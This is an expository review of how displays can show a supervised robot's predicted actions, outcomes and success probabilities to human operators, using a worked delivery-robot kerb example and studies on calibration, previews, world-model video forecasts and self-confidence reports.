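# Learning from operator data how to show a robot's predicted outcomes and uncertainty

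## The operator, the robot and the decision a display serves

In human supervision of robots, the robot does most of a task by itself while a person, the operator, watches and can approve, correct or replace its actions. The operator often works far from the robot, using a display that may show the robot's planned path, the expected result and an indication of how likely that result is. Research on these displays aims to help the operator decide when to step in, and draws on robotics, statistics, decision theory and the psychology of judgement.

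The engineer Thomas Sheridan studied this arrangement as supervisory control. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) places a computer between the human operator and the process under control. The computer runs the process, and the operator interacts with the computer. The operator has six jobs: planning, giving the computer commands, monitoring, noticing when it has failed or finished, intervening, and learning from experience. A display of predicted outcomes mostly affects monitoring and intervening.

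Some people now monitor robots remotely for a living. *Attune* (2026), a paper about a tool for studying where robot operators direct their attention, includes sidewalk delivery robots among the systems monitored this way. It links badly designed interfaces to high workload, poor memory and misplaced attention. *CostNav* (2025), a benchmark that puts economic costs on robot navigation, reproduces one company's estimate that its delivery robots can navigate over 80 per cent of their environment autonomously. Human help with the rest costs money, and operators waste that money when they step in at the wrong moments.

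### From the robot's plan to the operator's action

Supervision through a display runs in a loop. A forecasting system estimates what the robot's plan will lead to, and the interface presents that estimate so that the operator can see, hear or feel it. The operator acts, an outcome follows, and the loop starts again from the new situation.

*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) describes a working version for a robot arm. An extended-reality view lays computer graphics over the scene, with coloured spheres marking the path the arm's working end is about to follow. In one task, the arm must pick up a carrot and put it in a pot. If the spheres lead to the pot before the arm has grasped the carrot, the operator holds down a trigger and steers the arm by hand. Releasing the trigger immediately returns control to the robot. The spheres stay visible throughout, so the operator can see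 when the robot's plan has become acceptable again.

A robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a mapping from states to actions, where a state is the situation at a given moment. Many current robots learn their policies from demonstrations, and nobody can tell just by inspecting such a policy what it will do in a new place. Habibian and colleagues described the resulting gap between what a robot has learned and what its human teacher thinks it has learned, and observed that research on robot learning and research on interfaces had mostly proceeded separately.

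A *predicted outcome* is a forecast of what will happen if the robot carries out its present plan. The spheres above are one kind. Another is a single probability. In *VLAConf*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance that the robot's present attempt will eventually succeed, given the instruction and everything the robot has observed so far. This estimate is available before the first movement and changes during the attempt. It is easily confused with the probability that a policy assigns to its own next movement, which may be high even when no movement can rescue the task. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) tested policies that turn camera images and written instructions into motor commands, and found in simulation that this probability could stay high on attempts that had already failed.

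The *interface mapping* is the rule that turns the system's information into what the operator perceives, and a *signal* is one particular thing the interface presents, such as a number, a light pattern or a drawn path. Christie and Losey (2023), in *LIMIT*, gave this part of the loop a compact notation. Write s for the state, which the operator can see, and θ for the hidden information, which only the interface has. Write x for the signal and a for the operator's action. The interface mapping is then P(x | s, θ), the probability of each signal given the state and the hidden information. The operator has a policy too, P(a | s, x), which runs from what the operator can see to what the operator does. Putting the two together gives

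P(a | s, θ) = Σₓ P(a | s, x) · P(x | s, θ).

The left side describes how the operator's actions depend on information the operator never sees directly. A designer controls only the last factor on the right, while the other depends on the operator and varies from one operator to another. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices intervened early, while intermediate and expert operators waited until the robot ran into obstacles. Experts then guided the robot away from the points where it failed, whereas less experienced operators often sent it on needless detours. A warning that suits one group could easily come too late or too often for another.

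*Operator data* are records of the states, signals shown, actions taken and results in such interactions. Designers have traditionally fixed the interface mapping by hand, but a system can also learn it from these records, as Christie and Losey proposed. The records show whether the robot's plan worked only if the operator let it proceed. If the operator took over, they show how the takeover went but not whether the robot would have managed alone.

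### A delivery robot at a kerb

In an invented example of the operator's choice, a delivery robot meets four kinds of kerb equally often. On its own, it tips over or gets stuck 2, 5, 15 and 30 per cent of the time on the four kinds respectively. The penalty is 100 points for a failure and zero for a success. The operator can instead take over and drive the robot up the kerb, which always carries a total penalty of 10 points.

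If the chance of failure is p, the operator loses an average of 100 × p points by letting the robot proceed and 10 points by taking over. The operator should therefore take over when p exceeds 10 per cent.

| Chance of failure | Average cost if the robot proceeds | Cost of taking over | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 10 | Let it proceed |
| 5% | 5 | 10 | Let it proceed |
| 15% | 15 | 10 | Take over |
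| 30% | 30 | 10 | Take over |

Weather forecasters have long used the same reasoning for people who must decide whether to protect themselves against ice or rain. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* shows that a user should act whenever the probability of the event exceeds C/L, where C is the cost of protection and L is the loss if the event strikes an unprotected user. At the kerb, C/L is 10/100. The ratio varies a great deal between users. The published values Richardson collects include 0.03 for raisin drying and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. An operator with several robots waiting might count a takeover as 20 points, which raises C/L to 20/100, and would then be right to leave the robot alone at the kerb, where the probability is 15 per cent.

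The rule's assumptions can fail in real supervision. It assumes that every consequence can be scored on one scale and that the operator cares only about the average over many crossings. An operator who is especially worried about a single bad accident would take over at a lower risk. The kerb example also assumes that takeovers never fail. If 2 per cent of them failed and each failure lost the same 100 points, taking over would lose 12 points on average and the threshold would rise to 12 per cent.

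Now suppose the display shows one line of text, "most likely outcome: success". The line is true at all four kerbs, since the robot succeeds 70 per cent of the time even at the worst one. Because the line is the same at every kerb, it doesn't help the operator tell at which ones they should take over. An operator who follows it lets the robot proceed every time and loses 13 points per crossing on average, the mean of 2, 5, 15 and 30. An operator who took over every time without looking at the display would lose only 10 points per crossing.

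The trouble is that "most likely" contains a hidden threshold of 50 per cent, which would be right for an operator who loses 50 points for each takeover. Richardson points out that applying a threshold to a probability turns it into a yes-or-no forecast, and that no single threshold suits everyone. Richardson's figures are for forecasts, five days ahead, of more than a millimetre of rain in a day. A single yes-or-no forecast was of no benefit to users whose C/L lay below 0.2 or above 0.6, while probabilities from the same forecasting centre helped a much wider range of users. These calculations assume ideal users who apply the right threshold every time. Experiments are needed to show whether people at a screen come anywhere near that.

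### Chance and ignorance

A failure probability can be uncertain in two senses. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the usual definitions. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance, as in a coin toss, and no further information removes it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from ignorance. In the paper's example, a person who doesn't know Swahili may be as unsure whether "kichwa" means "head" or "tail" as they are about the coin, but they can look the word up in a dictionary.

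*TRIAGE* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) gives robot examples of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Random noise in a robot arm's sensor readings is aleatoric. A change in friction or in an object's weight produces epistemic uncertainty when the robot's model of its own movements does not include it. In simulation, the controller responded to noise by getting a cleaner reading and leaving the action unchanged, and to changed friction or weight by moving more gently. With both disturbances present, it succeeded in 80.4 per cent of attempts. A controller that merged the two signals and applied both remedies whenever either signal rose succeeded in 59.4 per cent, and the unmodified policy in 44.6 per cent. When only friction or weight had changed, the merged version did worse than the unmodified policy in every condition tested. The absolute success rates somewhat overstate what the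 method would achieve on a physical robot, because the simulator supplied the cleaner readings from its own record of the true state, which no physical robot has. No operator took part, but one would plausibly want the same distinction, since a dirty camera and an unfamiliar surface require different help.

At the kerb, the difference lies in how much evidence supports an estimate. Suppose a company has records of 1,000 attempts at dry concrete kerbs, with 50 failures, and 20 attempts at snow-covered ones, with one failure. Both records give an estimated failure rate of 5 per cent. A conventional 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 6.5 per cent for the dry kerbs and from under 1 to roughly 25 per cent for the snowy ones, so the second interval includes the operator's threshold. If the operator must choose at once and 5 per cent is the best estimate in both cases, the choice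 is the same. Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge that the source of uncertainty may be irrelevant to a forced decision. It matters once the operator can delay, ask for another camera angle or send the robot to practise on snow, because more information reduces the uncertainty that comes from ignorance.

The boundary between chance and ignorance depends on the equipment. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that a new kind of measurement can resolve uncertainty that looked like pure chance. A robot with a better sensor, for example, might detect the loose stone that had made its wheels slip seemingly at random. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argued that researchers use each of the two terms for several incompatible quantities, and that reasoning should start from the decision and its possible losses. On their account, uncertainty is the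 loss a decision-maker expects after choosing the best available action. For the four kerbs, that gives 2, 5, 10 and 10 points. The kerbs with failure probabilities of 15 and 30 per cent are equally uncertain for this operator, who takes over at both, although ranking them by the spread of outcomes would separate them. The terms "chance" and "ignorance" still help explain why a forecast is uncertain, but they do not by themselves determine what to put on the screen.

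### Calibration

The 10 per cent rule works only if a reported 10 per cent means what it appears to mean. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Zollo and Zemel write it for a robot that reports a confidence C, with Y equal to 1 when the task succeeds and 0 when it fails:

P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c, for every value c.

If a robot's confidence is calibrated, 80 per cent of the attempts for which it reports 80 per cent confidence should succeed. In 1984 Sheridan used "calibration" more broadly, for the agreement of one person's or machine's expectations with the truth or with those of another person or machine.

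Poor calibration leads to a worse decision when it moves a forecast across the operator's threshold. A system that reported half the true failure rate would show 7.5 per cent at the kerb where the robot fails 15 per cent of the time. An operator applying the rule correctly would let the robot proceed, and would lose 5 points more on average than by taking over. At the kerb with a 2 per cent failure rate, the same error would not change the operator's decision.

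Good calibration is not enough either. Suppose the robot fails at 13 per cent of kerbs overall and the display shows "13 per cent chance of failure" at every kerb. The display is perfectly calibrated, but it is as useless for telling one kerb from another as the line about the most likely outcome. A common measure that reflects this weakness is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better. The constant forecast scores about 0.113, and a forecast that gives each kerb its true rate scores about 0.101. The difference looks small, but only the second forecast lets the operator sort the kerbs by risk. As Zollo and Zemel note, the score rewards forecasts that move away from the overall average as well as forecasts that match the frequencies.

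All of this concerns the number the forecasting system produces. The operator may misread it, distrust it or apply the wrong threshold, so a forecast with an excellent Brier score can still lead to a poor decision. A company that builds a display for its kerb operators therefore has to decide whether to show them a path, a probability, a graph or a set of possible results. It also has to find out whether a system can learn a better interface mapping from the operators' own data, including data from operators who read the same signal differently. To tell whether the display improves decisions, the company has to compare the operators' scores with what they could have achieved without it and with the most it could have added, which is its value of information.

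## Showing what the robot is about to do

A preview shows the operator the robot's next move before it happens. It may be a drawn path, a transparent copy of the robot, a coloured map or a video. Previews that look similar can show any of four different things.

The *command* is what the robot will send to its motors, for example a list of positions for its gripper. The *predicted motion* is the path its body will take, which differs from the command if a joint reaches its limit or a heavy load drags the arm down. The *predicted consequence* is the effect of that motion on the world, such as whether a stack of blocks stays up. The *inferred goal* is the robot's estimate of what the operator wants, such as which of two cups to fetch.

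A robot arm must carry a full cup of coffee from a counter to a table. The display shows its planned path as a smooth curve that avoids every obstacle. The arm follows the curve to the millimetre but stops too sharply and spills the coffee. The command was sensible, the robot had the right goal and the predicted motion was accurate. To warn the operator directly, the display would have had to predict what would happen to the coffee. If the curve were drawn as dots at equal time intervals, an experienced operator might notice that the last dots were far apart and expect a hard stop, but would still have to predict the spill without the display's help.

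| What the preview shows | In the coffee example | A mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Positions for the gripper | A position beyond the arm's reach |
| Predicted motion | The curve the arm will follow | The elbow hitting the counter |
| Predicted consequence | The cup and coffee afterwards | A spill |
| Inferred goal | This cup, to that table | The wrong cup |

The same gap appears at the kerb, where the robot fails 15 per cent of the time. If every failure comes from a crooked approach that shows in the drawn path, the operator can take over only on crooked approaches and lose 1.5 points per crossing on average, instead of 10 for taking over every time. If the failures come from wheels slipping on a wet edge, the path looks the same whether or not the robot is about to fail, so the operator gains nothing from seeing it.

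Colour can add a warning to a previewed path without showing the outcome of the movement. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) recommends playing back the planned movement as a transparent robot whose arm turns from blue to red when the robot cannot reach a position or can barely reach it. The colour reflects only the robot's reach, so the arm would stay blue if it was about to spill coffee from a position it could reach easily.

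### Predictor displays for delayed control

Much of the early work on previews dealt with communication delays. In *Graphics Simulation and Training Aids for Advanced Teleoperation*, Kim, Schenker and Bejczy put the round-trip delay between the ground and a robot in low Earth orbit at 2 to 8 seconds, and noted that people struggle to control a distant arm once the delay exceeds about one second. Operators coped by moving the arm a little, waiting to see what happened, and moving it again.

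A predictor display removes much of the waiting. Sheridan (1984) described one that draws a computer model of the arm over the delayed video. The model responds to the operator's hand at once and appears where the real arm will be when the command reaches it. If the operator stops moving, the video catches up and the two arms coincide. Sheridan reported that the display cut completion times by "50-150 percent" for delays of 1 to 3 seconds. Completion time can't fall by more than 100 per cent, so the figure must mean something else, perhaps a gain in speed.

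Early predictors drew the arm as a stick figure. Bejczy, Kim and Venema (1990), in *The phantom robot*, replaced it with a detailed graphic of the whole arm, which the real arm followed after the delay. In a preliminary experiment with a simple tapping task, the phantom significantly improved performance when the arm was moving freely and the delay was long. They concluded that general three-dimensional tasks would need two views or a stereoscopic display, because a single flat picture conveys depth poorly.

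The technique also worked outside the laboratory. According to the news release *remote control technology turned over to private industry* (1993), operators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory sent commands over the internet to a robot arm at the Goddard Space Flight Center, which exchanged a module on a mock-up satellite. NASA had originally designed the task for astronauts in pressurised suits. *Augmented Reality Predictive Displays to Help Mitigate the Effects of Delayed Telesurgery* (2018) applies the technique to surgery, overlaying the predicted positions of instruments on video with a one-second round-trip delay. For remote driving, *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022) cites a study by Dybvik in which a simple predictive display brought a 20 per cent improvement among 57 participants.

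Predictor displays have the same kind of limit as the coffee example. The phantom forecasts motion, but once the hand touches something, the result also depends on forces and small misalignments that the graphic leaves out. Kim and colleagues found the displays useful while the arm moved through free space in surroundings that barely changed. For contact and insertion, they relied on a compliant arm, which yields when it meets resistance.

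These operators also chose every movement themselves, so they knew the goal and the command and lacked only an up-to-date view of the arm. An operator who supervises an autonomous robot has to judge a plan that someone or something else made. Kim and colleagues' "preview display" was closer to that situation. It could play a movement that engineers had planned in advance, and the operator could inspect it before sending any command to the robot.

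### A preview for correcting a robot that learns

PHIL, the system with the coloured spheres and the carrot in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, shows the operator a learned policy's predicted actions while the robot is moving. The policy predicts 30 actions at a time and the robot carries out 20 per second, so each prediction covers 1.5 seconds. After 10 actions, or half a second, the policy makes a new prediction and the robot discards the remaining 20. Only the first third of the displayed path is therefore firm, and the rest may change at the next update.

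The operator sees the spheres through a headset. They form two lines that trace the two tips of the gripper, showing its position, its tilt and whether it is open. The lines get darker towards the later actions. This is a preview of the command, so it would show the gripper tilting the coffee cup but would not show the coffee.

When the operator takes over to prevent an expected error, the policy keeps making a prediction every half-second, but the robot doesn't follow it. PHIL pairs each of these predictions with the 30 actions the robot carried out from the same moment. It counts the predictions as rejected, except for the last one on display when the operator lets go, which it counts as accepted.

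The pairs then serve to retrain the policy. Write c for the situation, A⁻ for the rejected actions and A⁺ for those the robot carried out. The imitation loss ℓ(A, c) measures how badly the policy reproduces the actions A in that situation, so a low value means a good match. For each pair, training tries to reduce

−log σ(β[ℓ(A⁻, c) − ℓ(A⁺, c)]),

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the comparison counts. The quantity falls as the policy comes to match the operator's correction better than its own rejected plan. A further term keeps the policy imitating its original demonstrations, so that it does not forget them.

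PHIL builds on predictive preference learning, which Cai, Peng and Zhou published in 2025. Like PHIL, the earlier method shows the operator the robot's predicted paths. When the operator takes over, it applies the preference behind that takeover to the future states the robot was expected to reach. The earlier work used simulated driving and manipulation, while PHIL used a physical arm.

They compared PHIL with HG-DAgger, an older method in which the operator watches the robot without a preview and takes over when something goes wrong or seems about to. The policy then learns to imitate the corrections. Each method had five episodes of corrections per condition. The tasks were picking up a banana, folding a towel, cooking the carrot and putting a lemon in a drawer. Averaged over tasks and amounts of training data, the retrained policies succeeded in 44.0 per cent of attempts with HG-DAgger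 and 70.3 per cent with PHIL. With a larger pretrained policy, tested on all the tasks except the banana, the success rates were 57.8 per cent with HG-DAgger and 76.9 per cent with PHIL.

That comparison changes both the preview and the training method, so the researchers separated their effects in a further experiment with the smallest sets of demonstrations. The table gives the average success rate over the four tasks, with 25 attempts at each. Before any corrections, the policy averaged 16 per cent.

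| Training method | Corrections without preview | Corrections with preview | Some of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the corrections (HG-DAgger) | 37% | 40% | 52% |
| Favour corrections over rejected plans (PHIL) | 31% | 54% | 12% |

With imitation, the preview added 3 percentage points, which chance could easily produce in 100 attempts, and towel folding got worse. With PHIL's training method, it added 23 points. That method did worse than imitation when the corrections came without a preview, so neither the preview nor the training method explains the gain alone. In the last column, two previewed episodes and three without a preview gave the best average for imitation but left PHIL's policy worse than before it had any corrections, which suggests that previewed corrections are not simply better data. Each column also rests on five episodes per task, and another five might have produced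 a different policy. The operators wore the headset only when they had the preview, so the preview's measured effect includes any effect of the headset.

The preview's effect is clearer in a separate count of unnecessary undoing movements. People who correct a robot after an error must first undo the error, and a policy that imitates them can learn to make undoing movements when nothing is wrong. The researchers counted these movements in 120 successful runs for each way of collecting corrections, and used imitation to train every policy. Policies trained on corrections without a preview made 214 such movements, compared with 21 for policies trained on previewed corrections. Operators who saw the preview had evidently stepped in early enough that they had less to undo.

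All these figures concern the robot after retraining. The paper doesn't report how many operators took part, how many errors they missed, or how many good plans they interrupted. At the kerb, an operator who takes over when the robot would have managed alone loses 10 points unnecessarily. PHIL would record that takeover like any other rejection. A preview could therefore yield useful training data while the operator's decisions got worse, or improve those decisions without yielding useful data.

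### What happens when people use previews

The result least favourable to previews comes from *The impact of human-robot interface design* (2014), a study of 42 people who worked with a simulated robot that learned as it went along. The researchers varied how much the surroundings changed, what the display showed about the link between the surroundings and the learned behaviour, and whether it previewed that behaviour. Previews made performance worse and led people to use the automation less. Brief notifications about changes in the surroundings improved performance, increased use of the automation and reduced workload.

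Showing the robot's inferred goal has had better results. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, had 25 people steer a robot arm by joystick while the robot estimated which object they wanted and helped them towards it. The system combined the person's movements with the robot's, giving the robot's more weight when its confidence in the estimate was higher. Some displays gave only the most likely object, as a box on the screen or a spoken name. Fuller versions added other candidates and the robot's confidence in each. The estimation and control software was the same throughout, so any differences came from the display and how people responded to it.

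With every display, the robot's estimate matched the person's assigned target more of the time and switched between objects less often than with no display. The fuller displays brought no significant further gain on either measure. Trust rose significantly only when people saw a single box in a cluttered sorting task, where it averaged 5.52 on a seven-point scale, against 4.56 without feedback. Preferences also depended on the task. In a simple shelving task, 52 per cent of people liked the full visual display best, but only 16 per cent did in the sorting task. Agreement about the goal is valuable in shared control because a wrong estimate pulls the arm the wrong way, but a robot that has identified the right object can still mishandle it, for example by spilling a cup.

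A preview of an action's consequences has to account for physical properties that a camera cannot detect, such as weight and friction. *Probabilistic Physics Digital Twin for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu, Chandirasekar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that simulates setting an object down at many places, trying several plausible values for these properties at each one. The system averages the resulting disturbance at each place and colours the surfaces from blue for stable to red for unstable. The full map takes about 4.4 minutes to settle, so the system displays partial results in the meantime.

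In simulation, using several plausible values instead of one best guess cut the rate of sliding failures from 16.2 to 11.7 per cent and tipping failures from 25.8 to 18.3 per cent. A much simpler rule, which used only the objects' shapes and allowed for inaccurate placement, had one tipping failure in 360 trials. But it did nothing to prevent sliding, which depends on friction.

Eight people then tried the heat map on three stacking tasks. They completed the stack in 19 of 24 attempts with the guidance and 17 of 24 without it. On the one task where the stack could tip, four people succeeded with guidance and two without. Hu and colleagues call the study "descriptive only" because it was small and because the guided version also moved each object automatically to a nearby, more stable spot. The heat map itself may not have caused any of the extra successes. One participant preferred the guidance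 despite succeeding less often with it, so people's preferences are not a reliable guide to which display helps them.

These studies disagree partly because the researchers measured different things. PHIL's figures are for a retrained robot, Belsare and colleagues measured agreement about a goal, and Hu and colleagues counted finished stacks that the computer had helped to straighten. But the delay experiments and the 2014 study both measured how well people did their task, and they had opposite results.

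One possible explanation is that the displays supplied different missing facts. Under delay, the operator doesn't know where the arm is now, and the phantom shows this. In the 2014 task, people had to judge whether behaviour the robot had learned earlier still suited its surroundings. A notification that the surroundings had changed was directly relevant to that judgement, whereas a preview of the behaviour left people to work out for themselves whether it was still suitable.

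People may also overreact to movements that look clumsy but work. Suppose that at the kerb where the robot fails 5 per cent of the time, its planned path wobbles on half the crossings, and the wobble is unrelated to failure. An operator who takes over at every wobble loses an average of 7.5 points per crossing, compared with 5 for one who always lets the robot proceed, and uses the automation half as often. This would match the 2014 result of lower performance and less use of the automation, but it is only a conjecture about those participants. A direct test would include clumsy paths that succeed and smooth ones that fail, and count takeovers on each.

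### Video forecasts from learned world models

Video could show the coffee as well as the arm. A *world model* is a learned system that predicts how a scene will change in response to actions. The version most relevant to displays takes recent camera images and the robot's planned actions, and generates video of what the camera would see if the robot carried them out. According to *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, such video must not only look real but also stay coherent over time, follow the given actions, obey physics and remain stable over long forecasts.

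A forecast can fail on all of these and still look realistic. *FutureWorlds* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) explains one cause. Many models generate each frame from the frames before it. During training those earlier frames are real, but in use they are the model's own, so an early mistake affects every later frame. The resulting faults include an arm that hardly moves, a gripper in the wrong position and one object turning into another. In 32-frame forecasts on three datasets, Wu and colleagues reduced the difference between predicted and real video by 9 to 21 per cent relative to the best competing method on each dataset.

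Errors can appear much sooner. *ACTS* (2026) trained a model on recordings of people handling objects, then tested it on a remotely controlled robot without further training. In one forecast barely half a second long, the predicted view from a wrist camera shows a block growing and shifting, while the real view hardly changes. The predicted view from the camera overlooking the scene correctly shows the block staying in place. An operator who saw only the wrist view would have no reason to doubt that the block was about to move.

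A single clip can also mislead when the model is good. Wu and colleagues train their model by having it generate several different futures for the same actions and comparing these with real recordings. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model generates one clip at random for the kerb where the robot fails 15 per cent of the time. The clip shows a successful crossing 85 times out of 100, whether or not the actual crossing will succeed. An operator who takes over only when the clip shows a failure loses 14.25 points per crossing on average, compared with 10 for always taking over. Operators can see from a clip what a failure would look like, but they can learn almost nothing from one clip about how likely a failure is.

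Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation*, tested whether ready-made video models could serve the same purpose as the phantom robot by replacing a delayed camera image with an estimate of the current one. They gave five models nine frames of simulated driving and had them predict the next eight, about half a second of video. The models took between 1.3 and 3.9 seconds to generate each frame, but a live display at that frame rate allows only 0.067 seconds. The fastest model had some of the largest errors. At low resolution, its error shrank as the forecast went on, probably because the pictures were drifting towards a generic scene, not because the predictions were improving.

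Khalil and Kwon scored the models by the average difference in pixel brightness, which they acknowledge is a crude guide to usefulness. A small puddle of coffee would hardly change the score. They also did not compare the models with simply repeating the last frame. That comparison matters because, as *ACTS* notes, robots move slowly enough to make the repeated frame hard to beat.

Newer systems have solved the speed problem, at least in demonstrations. In *Ropedia W0* (2026), a person wearing a headset steers a robot's body through video that the model generates in real time. *DreamDojo* (2026) includes a similar demonstration with a virtual humanoid robot. Neither demonstration tested whether the video helped anyone decide when to take over from a real robot. *DreamDojo* did test whether predicted videos could help a computer choose between plans. The world model predicted a video for each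 of several candidate plans, a separate model scored the videos, and the robot carried out the plan with the best score. The robot succeeded nearly twice as often as when it chose a plan at random, so the predictions contained information that could improve a decision.

The computer judge can score every clip before the robot moves, but an operator at a kerb may have time to watch only one. Searches found no study that measured operators' decisions with and without video from a world model. Khalil and Kwon name such a study as a next step, and *X-World* (2026) cautions that its sample videos show how the predictions look but do not establish how they relate to success in controlling a robot.

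## Reporting how likely the robot is to succeed

Software that can simulate a robot's task can run the simulation many times and report how often the robot succeeds. Engineers call such a report a self-assessment, or *machine self-confidence*. In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) set out a method called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, which scores five factors in a robot's chance of success: whether its software has interpreted the user's wishes correctly, whether its model of the world is accurate, whether its planning program finds good plans, what results the plan is likely to bring, and how the robot has done on similar tasks. Earlier versions relied on experts to enter scores by hand for each situation. The newer method calculates them, though Israelsen and colleagues worked out the details only for the planning program and the likely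 results. They call the score for likely results *outcome assessment*.

### From 100 simulations to one word

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, used outcome assessment in a simple computer game. A robot crosses a grid, gaining 100 points if it reaches the goal, losing 100 if it falls into a crater, and losing 1 for every move. Before each task, the software simulates the crossing 100 times and records the total score z from each run. It then compares these scores with z*, the lowest score the operator would accept, which the researchers fixed at zero.

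The comparison uses two averages. U is the average amount by which the runs beat the minimum, counting a run that misses it as zero. L is the average amount by which they miss it, counting a run that beats it as zero:

U = (1/100) Σ max(zᵢ − z*, 0),  L = (1/100) Σ max(z* − zᵢ, 0).

The index is then

I = (U − L) / (U + L),

which runs from −1, when every run misses the minimum, to 1, when every run beats it. This is the formula of Israelsen and colleagues with its steepness setting at 1. The version printed in the 2022 paper lacks a logarithm and could never give a negative index when the minimum is zero, although the robots in the study did report grades that require one.

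Suppose the robot reaches the goal in 85 of 100 runs, scoring 70 points each time, and falls into a crater in the other 15, scoring −120 each time. Then U is 59.5, L is 18 and the index is about 0.54. The software converts the index into a word: "very bad" below −0.75, "bad" up to −0.25, "fair" up to 0.25, "good" up to 0.75 and "very good" above that. Here, the operator reads that the robot has "good confidence in navigating to the goal".

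At the kerb, a success scores 0 and a failure scores −100. A sensible minimum is −10, because the operator can always get that by taking over. Each success is then 10 points above the minimum, and each failure is 90 below it. If the chance of failure is p, the index is (10 − 100p) / (10 + 80p).

| Chance of failure | Index | Grade | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.69 | Good | Let it proceed |
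| 5% | 0.36 | Good | Let it proceed |
| 15% | −0.23 | Fair | Take over |
| 30% | −0.59 | Bad | Take over |

The index crosses zero at a failure rate of 10 per cent, which is the operator's threshold. The two match because U − L is the average score minus the minimum. If the minimum is what a takeover would score, a positive index means that letting the robot proceed is better on average than taking over. This no longer holds if the minimum is badly chosen. With a minimum of −50, the same four kerbs would be rated "very good", "very good", "good" and "good", and an operator who trusted those ratings would never take over.

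Each step from simulation to word loses information. The score combines different concerns into one number. In an example from Israelsen and colleagues, a delivery truck must reach its destination without being caught by a motorcycle gang. Because waiting lowers the score, the best-scoring plan takes risks, and the index mostly reflects whether the truck can arrive quickly and gives little weight to how well it can evade the gang.

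The number of simulations also affects what the robot reports. At the kerb with a 5 per cent failure rate, 100 simulations produce seven or more failures about 23 per cent of the time, and the robot would then report "fair" instead of "good" by chance.

The index also doesn't show how often the robot beats or misses the minimum, or by how much. A robot that beats the minimum by 15 points in 80 per cent of runs and misses it by 20 in the rest has an index of 0.5. A robot that beats it by 60 points in 20 per cent of runs and misses it by 5 in the rest has the same index and the same average score, but an operator who needs the job done would want to know that this second robot usually falls short.

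Finally, a single word can cover a wide range of risks. At the kerb, "fair" covers failure rates from about 6 to 16 per cent, which fall on both sides of the threshold. Conlon and colleagues also tell operators that "fair" means the robot is equally likely to exceed or fall short of their expectations, but the kerb robot is rated "fair" when it beats the minimum 85 per cent of the time. Their explanation would be right only if gains and losses were equally large. The next section covers how people read such words without an explanation.

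### What operators did with the reports

Conlon and colleagues recruited 155 people online to play the grid game. Participants could drive the robot themselves, let it drive, switch between the two at any time, or abort. They began each task with 5 bonus points and lost all 5 for a failure, 3 for an abort, and 0.1 for each move made by hand. This gave them a reason to use the automation when it was likely to work. Every participant did some tasks without reports. On the other tasks, some participants saw grades calculated from the simulations and others saw grades picked at random.

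Calculated reports significantly reduced failures compared with no reports. The paper gives an effect size of 0.22 (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one), but its test statistic and number of tasks imply about 0.15. Replacing an erratic driver with a competent one had an effect of 0.35, so improving the robot helped more than adding reports. Operators also aborted more missions when they had reports, so some of the avoided failures may have been missions they gave up. That is still a gain if those missions would have failed.

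Participants drove more of the way themselves when the grade was "bad" or "very bad" and left more to the robot when the grade was "good" or "very good". They tended to do so even when the grades were random, so the reports influenced people, but people did not reliably detect worthless ones.

*A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) summarises a larger experiment with a simpler choice. In it, 255 people each decided 40 times whether to dispatch the truck that had to avoid the gang. Different groups saw only the outcome assessment, only a score for the quality of the planning program, both, or neither. The penalty was heavy for a capture and light for a cancelled delivery. The reports had a strong positive effect on total score and a negligible effect on decision time. In their fuller account, Israelsen and colleagues write that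 people who saw both reports did significantly better than the other groups, and they describe similar findings from a later experiment with a physical robot.

Trust changed less than performance. In the grid game, ratings of the robot's capability and reliability rose slightly with calculated reports, but not significantly. In the truck experiment, the increase was small. A useful report doesn't have to raise overall trust, because it should make people rely on the robot more in some tasks and less in others. A questionnaire completed after several tasks averages over those differences, so the share of driving left to the robot at each grade is more informative.

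### Telling one crossing from another

As explained in the first section, a display that shows a 13 per cent chance of failure at every kerb is calibrated but does not show which kerbs are riskier. With or without the report, an operator who takes over when the chance of failure exceeds 10 per cent will do so at every kerb, and one who loses 20 points for each takeover will always let the robot proceed.

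McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, studied a system that helped pilots detect and handle ice on an aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the system was overall, while the others saw continually updated information about its confidence in its current advice. Those who saw the updates had significantly fewer icing-related stalls, were more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working, and judged the system's accuracy better. Like the constant 13 per cent, an overall reliability figure can be correct but give a pilot no way to tell good advice from bad on a particular approach.

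The ability to tell cases apart is called *discrimination*. A common measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every success ranked above every failure.

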